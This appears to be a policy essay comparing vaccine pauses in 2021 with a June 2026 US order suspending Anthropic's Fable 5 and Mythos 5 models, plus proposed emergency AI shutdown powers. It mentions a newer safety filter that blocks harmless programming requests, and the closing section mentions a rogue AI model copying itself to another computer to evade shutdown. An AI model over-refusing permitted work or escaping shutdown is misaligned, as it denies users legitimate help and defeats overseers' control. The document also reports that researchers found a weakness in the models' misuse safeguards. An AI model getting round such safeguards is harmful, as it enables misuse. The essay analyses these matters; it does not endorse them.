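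Survey experiments come closer to testing that. In *Factors Associated With US Adults' Likelihood of Accepting COVID-19 Vaccination*, Sarah Kreps and colleagues found that people were more hesitant about a hypothetical vaccine if it had an EUA rather than full approval. Pfizer's vaccine received an EUA on December 11, and authorization on December 2 would also have been an EUA. Full approval did not come until the following August. The finding is therefore of little use for judging the effect of a few weeks' delay, though it supports officials who wanted the EUA to look as much as possible like full approval.

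The choice of endorser had a clearer effect. *Endorsements vs. information* reports an October 2020 experiment in which about two-thirds of a control group intended to be vaccinated. Hearing that Trump endorsed the vaccine lowered that share by 9 points, and hearing that Fauci did raised it by 5.5. Among people who heard both endorsements, Fauci's cancelled out the drop from Trump's. This supports Carpenter's fear about an authorization that Trump celebrated just before an election, but it also suggests that the right messenger could have limited the damage.

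Other researchers found the opposite. *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?* cites studies from the summer of 2020 in which Trump's support made people more willing to take a hypothetical vaccine, and a later advertising campaign with his endorsement that increased actual vaccinations. Opinions may have hardened as the election approached. Because the results depend so much on the month, nobody can say with confidence what effect an October authorization would have had.

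The public could also be very tolerant of speed. David Broockman and colleagues surveyed people about human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers to get results sooner, and found high support. *Ethical acceptability of human challenge trials* objects that the survey described these trials as certain to shorten development and save hundreds of thousands of lives, when neither was guaranteed. That is a serious flaw in a measure of support for real trials, but the survey still found that people accepted the risk when told about the deaths that delay would cause. Carpenter told Cowen that he could also see an argument for challenge trials, though he doubted Cowen's claim that they would have saved hundreds of thousands of lives.

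The dispute over trust depends on how long any damage would have lasted. Suppose one in every 1,000 people who refused a vaccine later died because of it. Then 14 million extra refusals, about 5% of American adults, would cause 14,000 deaths, enough to cancel the gain from starting five weeks earlier in nursing homes. A permanent fall of 10 to 15 points in the share of adults willing to be vaccinated would cause two or three times as many deaths. But most adults could not get an injection until the spring, so a fall that faded by April would have caused almost no extra deaths. Borrell expected it to fade, and thought more than enough people would have been willing to take the scarce early doses.

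Trust was a much better reason to avoid an October authorization than to wait until December 10 to hold the committee meeting. By late November the election was over, the trial result was public, and the company had collected the safety data the FDA had asked for. Officials could have kept all of those safeguards and still met a week earlier.

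## The AstraZeneca and Johnson and Johnson vaccines in 2021

In the spring of 2021, regulators suspended two COVID-19 vaccines they had already authorized because a few recipients had developed rare blood clots. This is the closest case to a direct test of the invisible graveyard argument, since the clots had identifiable victims, while the people who would die for lack of a vaccine were known only as a statistic. In the United States, officials also published estimates of both harms before the suspension ended.

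### Seventeen countries in a week

By March 10, 2021, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union, knew of 30 cases of clotting among about 5 million people who had received AstraZeneca's vaccine. It said this was no more than expected among the same number of unvaccinated people (Jain and Lorgelly (2022), *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*). The World Health Organization advised countries to keep vaccinating. But by March 16, according to *Information and vaccine hesitancy*, 17 EU countries had suspended the vaccine, including Germany, France, Italy and Spain. Two days later the EMA said the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks. Most countries resumed within about a week, but Norway extended its suspension, and Denmark permanently stopped using the vaccine on April 14 (Fortune (2021)).

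Spain's health minister said her government was acting "in the interest of caution" and that the rare cases had prompted it to join other countries in suspending the vaccine. An official whose neighbors have all suspended a vaccine takes a bigger personal risk by continuing to use it, because any later death will look like his fault alone. The incentive explanation therefore predicts that suspensions will spread from country to country. But they might also spread because careful officials assume their neighbors know something they don't.

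The governments that stopped using the vaccine were right that something was wrong. The EMA had compared totals for clots of all kinds, and a total can be normal even when it includes a few very unusual cases. By early April, doctors had described patients with clots in odd places, such as the veins that drain the brain, together with a low count of platelets, the blood cells that normally help clots form. From the second week of April, 12 of the 28 countries that Jain and Lorgelly studied restricted the vaccine in younger people. But the syndrome was very rare, and a reason to stop vaccinating 30-year-olds is not necessarily a reason to stop vaccinating 75-year-olds.

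### Doses that Americans never used

The US government had bought AstraZeneca doses too, but the FDA never authorized them, and in March the Biden administration agreed to lend some to Canada and Mexico. On Conversations with Tyler, Tyler Cowen said that more than 15 countries had approved the vaccine and that the FDA's inaction had led to thousands of deaths. Daniel Carpenter answered that AstraZeneca had damaged its own credibility. The company had had production problems in Belgium, and the independent board monitoring its American trial had objected to how the company reported the results. Carpenter doubted that Americans would have taken the vaccine. Cowen asked why people who wanted it should suffer for the company's mistakes.

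AstraZeneca had not yet applied for an EUA, so the FDA had not refused one. Officials could have requested one themselves, as Rick Bright's agency had for hydroxychloroquine, but they would still have needed the company's data. The company and the government therefore shared responsibility for any wrongful delay.

The value of the doses depended on the month. The CDC estimated that giving Johnson and Johnson's vaccine to a million people over 50 a month sooner would prevent roughly 390 to 470 deaths at the infection rates of late March. If a first dose of AstraZeneca had protected people about as well, each million doses could have saved hundreds of Americans while vaccines were scarce. Once supply exceeded demand later that spring, the doses had little value in the United States but a great deal in countries with no vaccine. Deaths there were even less visible to American voters than those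 Friedman described. In the Niskanen Center interview, Alex Tabarrok blamed American indifference to the AstraZeneca vaccine on a "peculiar nationalism" and complained that it was still unapproved in May 2022.

### When the clots outweigh the virus

Johnson and Johnson's vaccine needed only one dose and could be stored in an ordinary refrigerator. The FDA authorized it on February 27, 2021. On April 13, the FDA and CDC recommended that states stop using it "out of an abundance of caution" (Morris and Mukherjee, 2021, *An abundance of caution with the Johnson & Johnson vaccine*). Six of about 6.8 million recipients had developed the unusual clots. All six were women aged 18 to 48, and one had died (Zimmer, Weiland and LaFraniere, 2021).

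The pause lasted ten days. On April 23 the CDC's advisory committee voted 10 to 4 to resume vaccinating all adults, and the FDA added a warning about clots. MacNeil, Su and colleagues (2021) report in *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* that doctors had by then confirmed 15 cases of clotting in 7.98 million doses. All 15 patients were women, 13 of them under 50, and three had died.

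CDC staff estimated for the committee how many COVID-19 deaths a million doses would prevent among people who would otherwise wait a month for another vaccine. For women under 50, CDC's *Population-Level Risk-Benefit Analysis* lists six deaths prevented and seven cases of clotting. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because most of the patients with clotting survived. If one in five dies, as in the first 15 cases, seven cases mean 1.4 deaths, compared with six prevented.

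The table applies that fatality rate to every group. The last column shows how long the wait for another vaccine would have to be for the Johnson and Johnson vaccine to be the safer choice.

| Group | Clotting deaths per million doses | COVID-19 deaths prevented by a month's earlier protection: low / average / high infection rate | Break-even wait, average infection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women 18–49 | 1.4 | 2 / 6 / 12 | 7 days |
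| Women 50 and over | 0.2 | 107 / 394 / 929 | about 20 minutes |
| Men 18–49 | 0.2 | 2 / 6 / 11 | 1 day |
| Men 50 and over | 0 | 127 / 471 / 1,113 | none |

For women under 50, six deaths prevented in 30 days is 0.2 a day, or 1.4 a week. A woman of 30 who could get Pfizer's or Moderna's vaccine within a week was safer waiting for it, since doctors had reported no cases of the syndrome after either one. The break-even wait was three weeks in a state with few infections and three and a half days in one with many.

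These figures for younger women are uncertain because they rest on a few deaths. Four of the 15 patients were still in intensive care, and if all four had died, the break-even wait at the average infection rate would have been about 16 days. No plausible correction changes the answer for people over 50.

Some people could not easily get another vaccine. Before the pause, 68% of the state and local vaccination programs that the CDC surveyed had been directing Johnson and Johnson's one-dose vaccine to homeless people, and 64% to people who could not leave home. The CDC's estimates imply that if stopping its use made women under 50 wait four months for a vaccine, 25 per million would die of COVID-19, compared with 1.4 per million who would die of clots if they got Johnson and Johnson's. By May 2022, when other vaccines were plentiful, the FDA limited Johnson and Johnson's to adults who couldn't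 or wouldn't take another, a limit that the same comparison of deaths supports.

### What ten days cost

The CDC also modeled the vaccine's effect on the whole country, including infections that vaccinated people would not pass on. At the rate before the pause, 17.5 million people would receive the vaccine over six months, which would prevent 882 to 2,226 deaths. Ten days at that rate is about a million vaccinations, and missing them would lead to roughly 50 to 130 more deaths if nobody made up the doses. Clots would have killed fewer than one person in that million.

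The real death toll was probably smaller, because some clinics quickly switched to Pfizer and Moderna, as *Experts weigh the potential harms of pausing Johnson & Johnson vaccinations* (Croll, 2021) reported during the pause. But the gap between 50 deaths and less than one is so wide that even a good deal of switching would not close it.

Officials could have closed most of that gap by pausing the vaccine only for women under 50. An opinion article in The Hill argued at the time that older people should have kept access to the vaccine, since their risk of dying of COVID-19 was more than a thousand times that of the young. The CDC's staff later modeled a rule that excluded everyone under 50, men included, and found that it would prevent far fewer deaths than vaccinating all adults. None of their five scenarios excluded only women under 50, who had 13 of the 15 cases.

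### The case for stopping anyway

Doctors often treat blood clots with heparin, a blood thinner. The new syndrome resembled a rare reaction to heparin, so the usual treatment could have made patients worse. On April 13 the CDC sent doctors an alert explaining how to recognize and treat the syndrome. Symptoms appeared 6 to 15 days after vaccination, so people vaccinated in the previous two weeks were still at risk. The alert may have saved some of their lives.

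The CDC could have sent the same alert without stopping vaccinations, although news of a widely reported pause was more likely to reach an emergency room doctor in time. Either way, few lives were at stake. The CDC expected about 45 cases in six months at the full rate of vaccination, and if one in five patients died, perfect treatment would have saved about nine people.

Officials also didn't know on April 13 how many cases they had missed, which was a sensible worry because the confirmed total rose from 6 to 15 in about a week. Carpenter's case for waiting applies well to younger women. For them, a ten-day wait would lead to about two deaths per million at the average infection rate, much the same as the clots would cause, and would let officials learn how common the clots were. For women over 50, the same wait would lead to about 130 deaths per million, which would be justified only if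 the true rate of clotting in their age group were some 700 times the rate doctors found.

The remaining defence of a pause is that it shows people that somebody is watching for side effects. If it persuades enough of them to accept vaccines, it could save far more lives than are lost because of missed doses. Researchers can check this against surveys and vaccination records.

### Did the pauses frighten people?

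Demand for Johnson and Johnson's vaccine fell sharply after its suspension. SurveyMonkey's *Poll* reports that among women aged 18 to 48 who were willing to be vaccinated, the share who would accept it fell from 46% to 17% in a week. The falls were similar among men and older people. An Economist/YouGov poll quoted in CEI's *Safety Cannot Be the Only Goal* found that the share of people who thought the vaccine was safe fell from 52% to 37%. In Europe, a YouGov survey in March found that people in France, Germany, Spain and Italy were more likely to call AstraZeneca's vaccine unsafe than safe.

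Confidence in vaccination as a whole seems to have held up much better. Northwestern University's *Attitudes toward vaccination more favorable after J&J vaccine pause* (2021) describes a survey of more than 18,750 Americans in April. The share in the two categories most willing to be vaccinated was 70% before the pause, 69% during it and 70% afterwards, although 74% of respondents knew about the pause. When the researchers questioned 1,143 unvaccinated people a second time, their attitudes had moved slightly in favor of vaccination.

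Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome*, looked only at unvaccinated people and found a less encouraging trend. The share who were hesitant grew by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and 0.4 points a day during it, then levelled off. This growth is hard to attribute to the pause, since it began earlier and slowed during the pause. Part of it may have come from willing people getting vaccinated and so leaving the group.

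The strongest evidence of harm comes from a Stanford undergraduate thesis, Kohler's *Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process* (2022), which modeled how vaccination would have spread without the pause. Kohler estimated that the pause led to 1.2 million fewer first doses a week, or 11 million fewer vaccinated Americans by mid-June, and that this could have caused up to 500 additional deaths. Vaccinations slowed sharply that spring for every manufacturer, but the COVID States Project's *Update on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause*, by the consortium behind the Northwestern survey, attributes the slowdown to the country running out of people eager to be vaccinated. Kohler's result depends on how many more people would have sought vaccination without the pause, which nobody observed.

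Jain and Lorgelly compared 19 European countries that suspended AstraZeneca's vaccine and later resumed it with nine that never stopped. After the suspensions, first-dose uptake of all COVID-19 vaccines was half a percentage point lower than it would have been if the two groups had moved in parallel, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They concluded that regulators shouldn't hold back from a pause for fear of damaging confidence. But their p-value of 0.86 implies a margin of error of about six points in either direction, so they could have missed a substantial fall. News of the suspensions also reached the nine comparison countries and may have worried people there. The study left out Denmark and Norway, which never resumed using the vaccine. De Vries, Claassen and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of the AstraZeneca suspensions on the public's vaccination intentions*, surveyed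 Dutch people shortly before and after their country's suspension and also reported no significant changes.

On balance, the pauses made people less willing to take particular vaccines but probably had little effect on their willingness to be vaccinated at all. That weakens the critics' claim that the pauses caused many people to refuse vaccination. It also gives little support to the idea that the pauses persuaded people to get vaccinated.

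Poor communication may have done some avoidable damage. In a preprint summarised by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness, 557 unvaccinated Americans read official web pages that mentioned "a small number of reports" of clots. There had been six, but 58% guessed 100 or more. Nearly half said the pause had reduced their confidence in vaccine safety.

### Omission bias

The invisible graveyard argument assumes that people would object to deaths from delay if they could see them. Psychologists have found that some people accept such deaths even when they know how many there would be. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal or greater harm from not acting.

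Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked 53 undergraduates to imagine a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent every case, but its side effects would kill some children, not necessarily the ones the disease would have killed. The students named the highest risk of death from side effects that the government should accept before making the vaccine compulsory. The vaccine would save lives overall at any risk up to 9 in 10,000, but 23% of the students would accept no risk and 57% chose a limit between 1 and 8. Only 9% chose 9 or 10.

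The students were then given a version where the vaccine could kill only children who would have died of the disease anyway. The share who accepted a risk of 9 rose to 47%. Both versions made the vaccine compulsory and saved the same number of lives, so a dislike of compulsion or a mistake about the total can't explain the change. Many students evidently did not want the government to kill a child who would otherwise have lived. Raising the price fivefold made almost no difference. In a second experiment, Ritov and Baron found that people were even more reluctant when told that some children were especially vulnerable to the vaccine, although no test could identify them and the overall risk was the same.

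A student whose limit was 5 in 10,000 counted one death from the vaccine as equal to two from the disease. In the first section's formula, v would be 0.5, even though both kinds of death were visible. Publishing better estimates of the harm from delay would not change that student's mind.

Other psychologists dispute how far this applies to vaccination. Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, asked 103 students and 192 other adults to choose whether to vaccinate when the risks of the disease and the vaccine were balanced, and a clear majority in both groups chose to vaccinate. They argued that earlier questionnaires had made people seem more reluctant than they were. People's choices followed the regret they expected to feel if things went badly, which led some to vaccinate and others to refuse.

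The underlying moral judgement has held up better. FORRT's *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, an entry in a database of replications, records a successful 2020 replication, with 313 people, of a related 1991 experiment that was not about vaccines. Participants again judged harm through action as more immoral than harm through inaction. A study summarised by The Communication Initiative tested a different prediction, that parents would find symptoms more severe when a vaccine caused them than when a disease did, and found no difference.

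### Whose caution was it?

If the public shares this bias, an agency that pauses a vaccine may be doing what voters want. CivicScience, a polling company, found that most American adults at least somewhat agreed that the Johnson and Johnson pause was necessary. It polled them after the government had announced the pause, so some may have been deferring to officials. Tabarrok partly blames the public for the FDA's caution.

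But the preferences Ritov and Baron measured would not justify the officials' pause. Even if each vaccine death counted 100 times, vaccinating women over 50 during those ten days would still be better than waiting. Only someone who would accept no vaccine deaths at all, like about a quarter of the students, would support stopping the vaccine for everyone. For women under 50, the risks of vaccinating and waiting were close, so even a mild omission bias would favor waiting.

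Ritov and Baron also note that people in positions of responsibility can show the opposite bias and prefer to act. Sencer's officials showed this bias in 1976, when they feared leaving a vaccine unused in the refrigerator. Stopping a vaccination program in 2021 was also an action, but officials could present it as refraining from harm while they checked the evidence.

The decision on April 23 is harder to attribute to fear. Officials knew of more clots and more deaths than when they paused the vaccine, and they allowed it again for all adults anyway, including the women most at risk. The four committee members who voted no said they wanted stronger language about that risk. Critics of the pause could reasonably ask why the agencies had not issued the same warning on April 13 and let people choose.

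## The June 2026 US order against two AI models

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, the AI company Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, barring foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a government licence. Anthropic had released them three days earlier. By about 10 p.m. it had switched both off for everyone, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on July 1. Both models were frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that the US government had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

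As with the Johnson and Johnson vaccine, officials stopped a product already in use after a report of possible harm. But they published no estimates like the CDC's with the June order, so outsiders have to judge it from the company's statements, a few official remarks and anonymous accounts from both sides.

### Voluntary review, ten days old

When Lutnick's letter arrived, official policy was that government review of AI models was voluntary. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2 and that was published in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to design a framework with AI companies. A company could ask whether its new model was a "covered frontier model" and, if so, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected partners. The director of the National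 Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were covered, using a classified test of their hacking ability. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorized "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Ten days later Anthropic needed a licence. This did not strictly contradict the executive order, because section 3(c) limits only what that section authorizes, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers. Lutnick used one of those powers to issue an export-control order, which bars a product from reaching foreign persons without a licence. Officials count giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as a "deemed export", even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, and some of its own employees were foreign nationals, so the ban on foreigners in effect applied to everyone.

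Lawyers disagree about whether export law allows this order. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress never designed these powers for AI systems that the public can use. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, argues in the government's favor that export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, and that a frontier model has both civilian and military uses. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, considers the question unsettled because the model stays on American servers and only access to it crosses a border.

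Before the order, a company could release a model unless officials objected, but under it Fable 5 stayed unavailable until officials agreed to its return. The 1962 drug law had made the same change for medicines.

### Thursday's warning and Friday's letter

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organizations that use it to find security holes in their own software.

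On Thursday, June 11, Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, told the administration that its researchers had found a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call about something else, and White House officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Anthropic's Mythos models because hackers might use them against banks. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

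Accounts of the next day conflict. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which relays reporting by Politico, describes senior officials spending about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that the government had not previously indicated that it considered Fable 5 a threat. An Anthropic source told Axios that an official called at 1 p.m. on Friday, gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and offered no details of the threat. Both sides agree that the company did not withdraw the models before the letter came, roughly a day after Jassy's warning.

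Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, said that the letter gave no specific details and that the company had received only verbal evidence. It also said that other publicly available models could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown the Amazon report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the order would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access.

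Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had ended without agreement. On June 26 Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 he withdrew the order altogether. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* quotes his statement that the government had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" fits poorly with the administration's position four weeks earlier, when it had disclaimed preclearance.

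### The same request to a friendlier company

During the same weeks, the White House asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, to limit its forthcoming model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI complied, but said it did not believe that "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default".

The two companies' very different standing with the White House offers the best available check on whether politics drove the June order. Anthropic had refused to sign a Pentagon contract allowing use of its models for "any lawful purpose", because it wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The administration then told federal agencies to stop using its products and labeled it a supply chain risk, which it had never done to an American business. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, had accused the company of trying to capture its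 regulators through "fear-mongering". At a G7 summit round table on June 17, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sat beside Trump, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sat across the room.

Officials restricted both companies' models, so hostility to Anthropic can't be the whole explanation. Hostility may still have influenced the method, since OpenAI received a request and Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties. But according to the officials, Anthropic received a request first and turned it down. Agreeing was also harder for Anthropic, because it meant recalling a product already on sale, while OpenAI only had to delay one.

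Officials had a more specific reason to distrust Anthropic, and it probably mattered more. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organizations, many of them overseas, that would receive access to its Mythos model. Officials approved the list, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

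A worry about foreign organizations on the access list would explain why the order covered Mythos 5, and an export control was the natural tool for addressing it. Amazon had reported a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, but Mythos 5's users already had the model with fewer safeguards, so the report gave little reason to take it away from them. Amazon's warning may therefore have prompted an order that some officials already wanted.

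### Who could check the claim

The government lacked an established way to judge a model. The framework was not due until August 1, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found it unclear what resources agencies would have for technical work such as building the classified test.

But the government did have testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates frontier models. Anthropic says that in the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organizations spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that nobody objected. It is unclear whether Lutnick consulted these testers before sending his letter. CAISI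 researchers later examined both the original safeguards and an improved version, and according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". So far only Anthropic has reported their opinion, but if its account is accurate, the department's own experts thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had prompted the department's order.

Prior testing also gives reason to doubt that a mandatory review would have achieved much. Officials had seen the model before its release but had not raised the problem that Amazon reported within two days of the release. Weeks of testing had not found it, though a 30-day review might have.

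This example shows the value of fast testing, using invented numbers because no one has published real ones. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that the weakness is serious. A serious weakness would cause $200 million of damage a day, and losing the models costs users and defenders $10 million a day. Suspending the models prevents an expected $20 million of damage a day at a cost of $10 million, so officials are right to suspend them even though the alarm is probably false. If testers show after two days that the alarm was false, the suspension has cost $20 million. If the models stay off for 18 days, it has cost $180 million.

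On these figures, the decision on June 12 was reasonable, but keeping the order in place was not. The crucial test was simply to try the same thing on weaker models already on the market. Anthropic said it had done this by Friday night, and later said that every weaker model it tried could match the most worrying of Fable 5's results. A government laboratory could probably have checked this over a weekend.

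Alongside the testing in those 18 days, however, Anthropic was training a new filter to block what Amazon had found and negotiating with the government. It promised officials earlier access to its most advanced models, technical staff to work beside government evaluators and a "significant" amount of computing power for their tests. Like drug companies' user fees, these promises add to the regulator's capacity. But drug companies got review deadlines in return, and Anthropic mentions no deadlines for officials in its account of its commitments.

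### After a warning, doing nothing is a decision

Jassy's call to Bessent changed the pressure on officials. If hackers had then used Fable 5 against a bank, investigators would have learned that a cabinet secretary had known about the weakness. Sencer's swine flu memo had put President Ford in much the same position.

No published remark shows an official reasoning this way about Fable 5, and there was a good-faith reason for alarm. Anthropic had repeatedly said that its Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release. An official who believed this would have worried about any gap in the safeguards meant to make one of them safe for the public.

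The order's harms were more visible than the incentive explanation implies. Unlike patients waiting for an unapproved drug, Fable 5's users knew what they had lost and who was responsible. Two days after the order, security specialists published an open letter asking the government to reconsider. *On Fable and Export Controls*, a statement by AI Village, which helped draft the letter, accepts that governments have a right to regulate these companies but asks for a more grounded and transparent process. In the first section's model, v was well above the level Friedman assumed, which may help explain why officials reversed themselves in under three weeks.

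The loss to people who defend computer systems was much less visible. Suppose a hospital's software supplier would have used Mythos 5 to find a security hole in late June, but the model was suspended and a criminal exploits the hole in the autumn. The hospital will blame the criminal or the supplier, and nobody will connect the break-in with the suspension. Such cases would be the closest equivalent to an invisible graveyard, though there is no evidence so far that any occurred.

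Lutnick could have reduced that loss by leaving Mythos 5 with its American users while officials examined Fable 5, much as regulators could have paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine only for women under 50. He took roughly this approach on June 26, two weeks after the order.

### What the 18 days cost

None of the companies, officials or critics in these accounts has quantified what users or defenders lost between June 12 and June 30. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", but that is the number who could use it, and few could have come to depend on it in three days. Users still had Anthropic's older models, including Opus 4.8, so most lost Fable 5's advantage over the next best model for about two and a half weeks.

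Some businesses probably lost more. In Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, lawyers warned companies that had built the models into their products to expect interruptions and to check whether any of their systems still sent requests to the models. Herrera and Nolan called the order an existential threat to Anthropic, which had filed to sell shares to the public. The threat passed, and they gave no estimate of lost sales.

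The order has ended, but the new filter still blocks harmless requests more often than the old one did, particularly during ordinary programming, and sends them to a weaker model. Anthropic says it is working to reduce these mistakes. Each one is trivial and their total effect is almost impossible to measure, so officials and companies can easily ignore them when choosing how strict a safeguard should be.

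The benefit hasn't been measured either. No one has shown that the order prevented an attack, and if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same things, it prevented very little. The government has published nothing to rebut Anthropic's claim. It may have evidence that it can't reveal, for example about who was trying to gain access, but the public has no way to check.

### Worse than an FDA?

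Anthropic objected mainly to the precedent. It said that no company can make safeguards that nobody will ever get around, so recalling a model for one narrow weakness would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if officials treated every company the same way. It also said that officials should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law. An administration official told Axios that the government did not consider other companies' models a threat because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. This implies a capability threshold, but the government had not told companies what it was.

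The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes any "FDA for AI" but argued that the June process was in some ways worse than one. The FDA has to give technical reasons tied to specific risks, companies can challenge its decisions, and Congress defines and oversees its powers. In June, Anthropic had to negotiate privately over an unpublished standard. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that "companies will not screw with the White House." Cato likewise concluded that companies will expect retaliation if they decline the supposedly voluntary tests.

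The FDA's record in 2020 supports part of this argument. The agency published its reasons for revoking the hydroxychloroquine authorization, but published rules did not stop it from delaying university laboratories' tests for most of February. A legal process would have let Anthropic see and answer the evidence, but perhaps not before it got its models back.

Another critic, Danny Jenkins, who runs the cybersecurity company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that anything that stops the development of technology "is just going to leave the U.S. behind", and that criminals don't care about export rules. The first point is a stronger objection to a system that delays every release than to a single 18-day interruption. The second is a better argument against this order, because even if Anthropic had been able to apply it literally, a rule based on nationality would not have stopped an American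 criminal.

Daniel Carpenter's case for waiting is strongest when a product is hard to withdraw, so it only partly supports the government. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 worldwide within five hours, which no regulator could do with a drug or a vaccine. Officials could therefore have left it up a little longer while they tested the claim. However, withdrawing a model doesn't undo an attack already carried out with it, and being able to withdraw it tomorrow won't reassure officials who think one more day could bring down a bank.

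### A framework that the public can't read

The framework was ready by its August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Semafor reported that companies are to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three people familiar with the policy, who said it covers the leading American models and exempts open models, which anyone can download and run.

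Carpenter's argument would suggest putting the emphasis on open models instead, because a company can't recall one once people have copied it. The exemption makes sense only as long as open models are much less capable, and Dahlkamp and colleagues note that they did not yet match the best American models. The exemption also spares Chinese developers, who are prominent in open models, a burden of review.

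A Semafor columnist objected that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods, but thought the secrecy mattered little. He argued that nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe, so the review mainly gives the government a head start in learning what new models can do, and that officials have good reason to keep that knowledge private. This is a fair defence of sharing information with the government, but it is less persuasive for a review that can delay a release.

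Secrecy also affects which mistakes officials are blamed for. If the NSA held back a harmless model, only the company would know enough to complain, and people could dismiss it as self-interested, as Friedman said they would dismiss a drug manufacturer. But if a model the NSA had approved were used in a major attack, everyone would hear about it. The agency would therefore have the incentive Friedman described to err towards holding models back, and users and outside experts would have less chance to correct that bias than they had in June.

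*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the government to publish the framework, and that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the arrangement because the NSA sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check, and because there are no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. The FDA also sets and applies its own standards, but it publishes them and takes advice in public. The federation proposed that officials publish the criteria for partners, and that the standards be assessed by independent research centers that the government already funds and that take no money from AI companies.

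Meanwhile the administration has moved towards leaving safety to the companies. On September 29 Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed a voluntary accord that Trump described as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A few days later he set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on December 3 the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to aim to have board committees review compliance by January 31, 2027. These are all promises by the companies. The accord doesn't bind the Commerce Department, so Lutnick could send another letter like the one of June 12, with as little notice.

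## Proposed emergency powers over AI

The June letter to Anthropic relied on powers that Congress had written for exports. By December 2026, California officials and members of Congress had proposed powers written for AI. The most far-reaching is an emergency shutdown order, which would let a government make a company immediately stop running or developing an AI system. None of these proposals is law, so nobody has seen how officials would use them. An official with this power could make either of the FDA's mistakes, and the design of the power would affect which mistake looked safer to the official.

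### What California proposes

On November 18, Governor Gavin Newsom released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report by a state agency that had consulted California's emergency services office and four outside experts. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, state officials could order a company to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of it. The order would take effect immediately, and the company could then ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order once the danger had passed, and investigate what happened.

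CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says the state's power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong. Each company would have to prove in advance that it could shut its models down. Rob Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* explains that testers would look for ways a shutdown might fail, such as a model copying itself to another computer. Wiblin strongly supports the plan and hosts the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that campaigns on AI risk.

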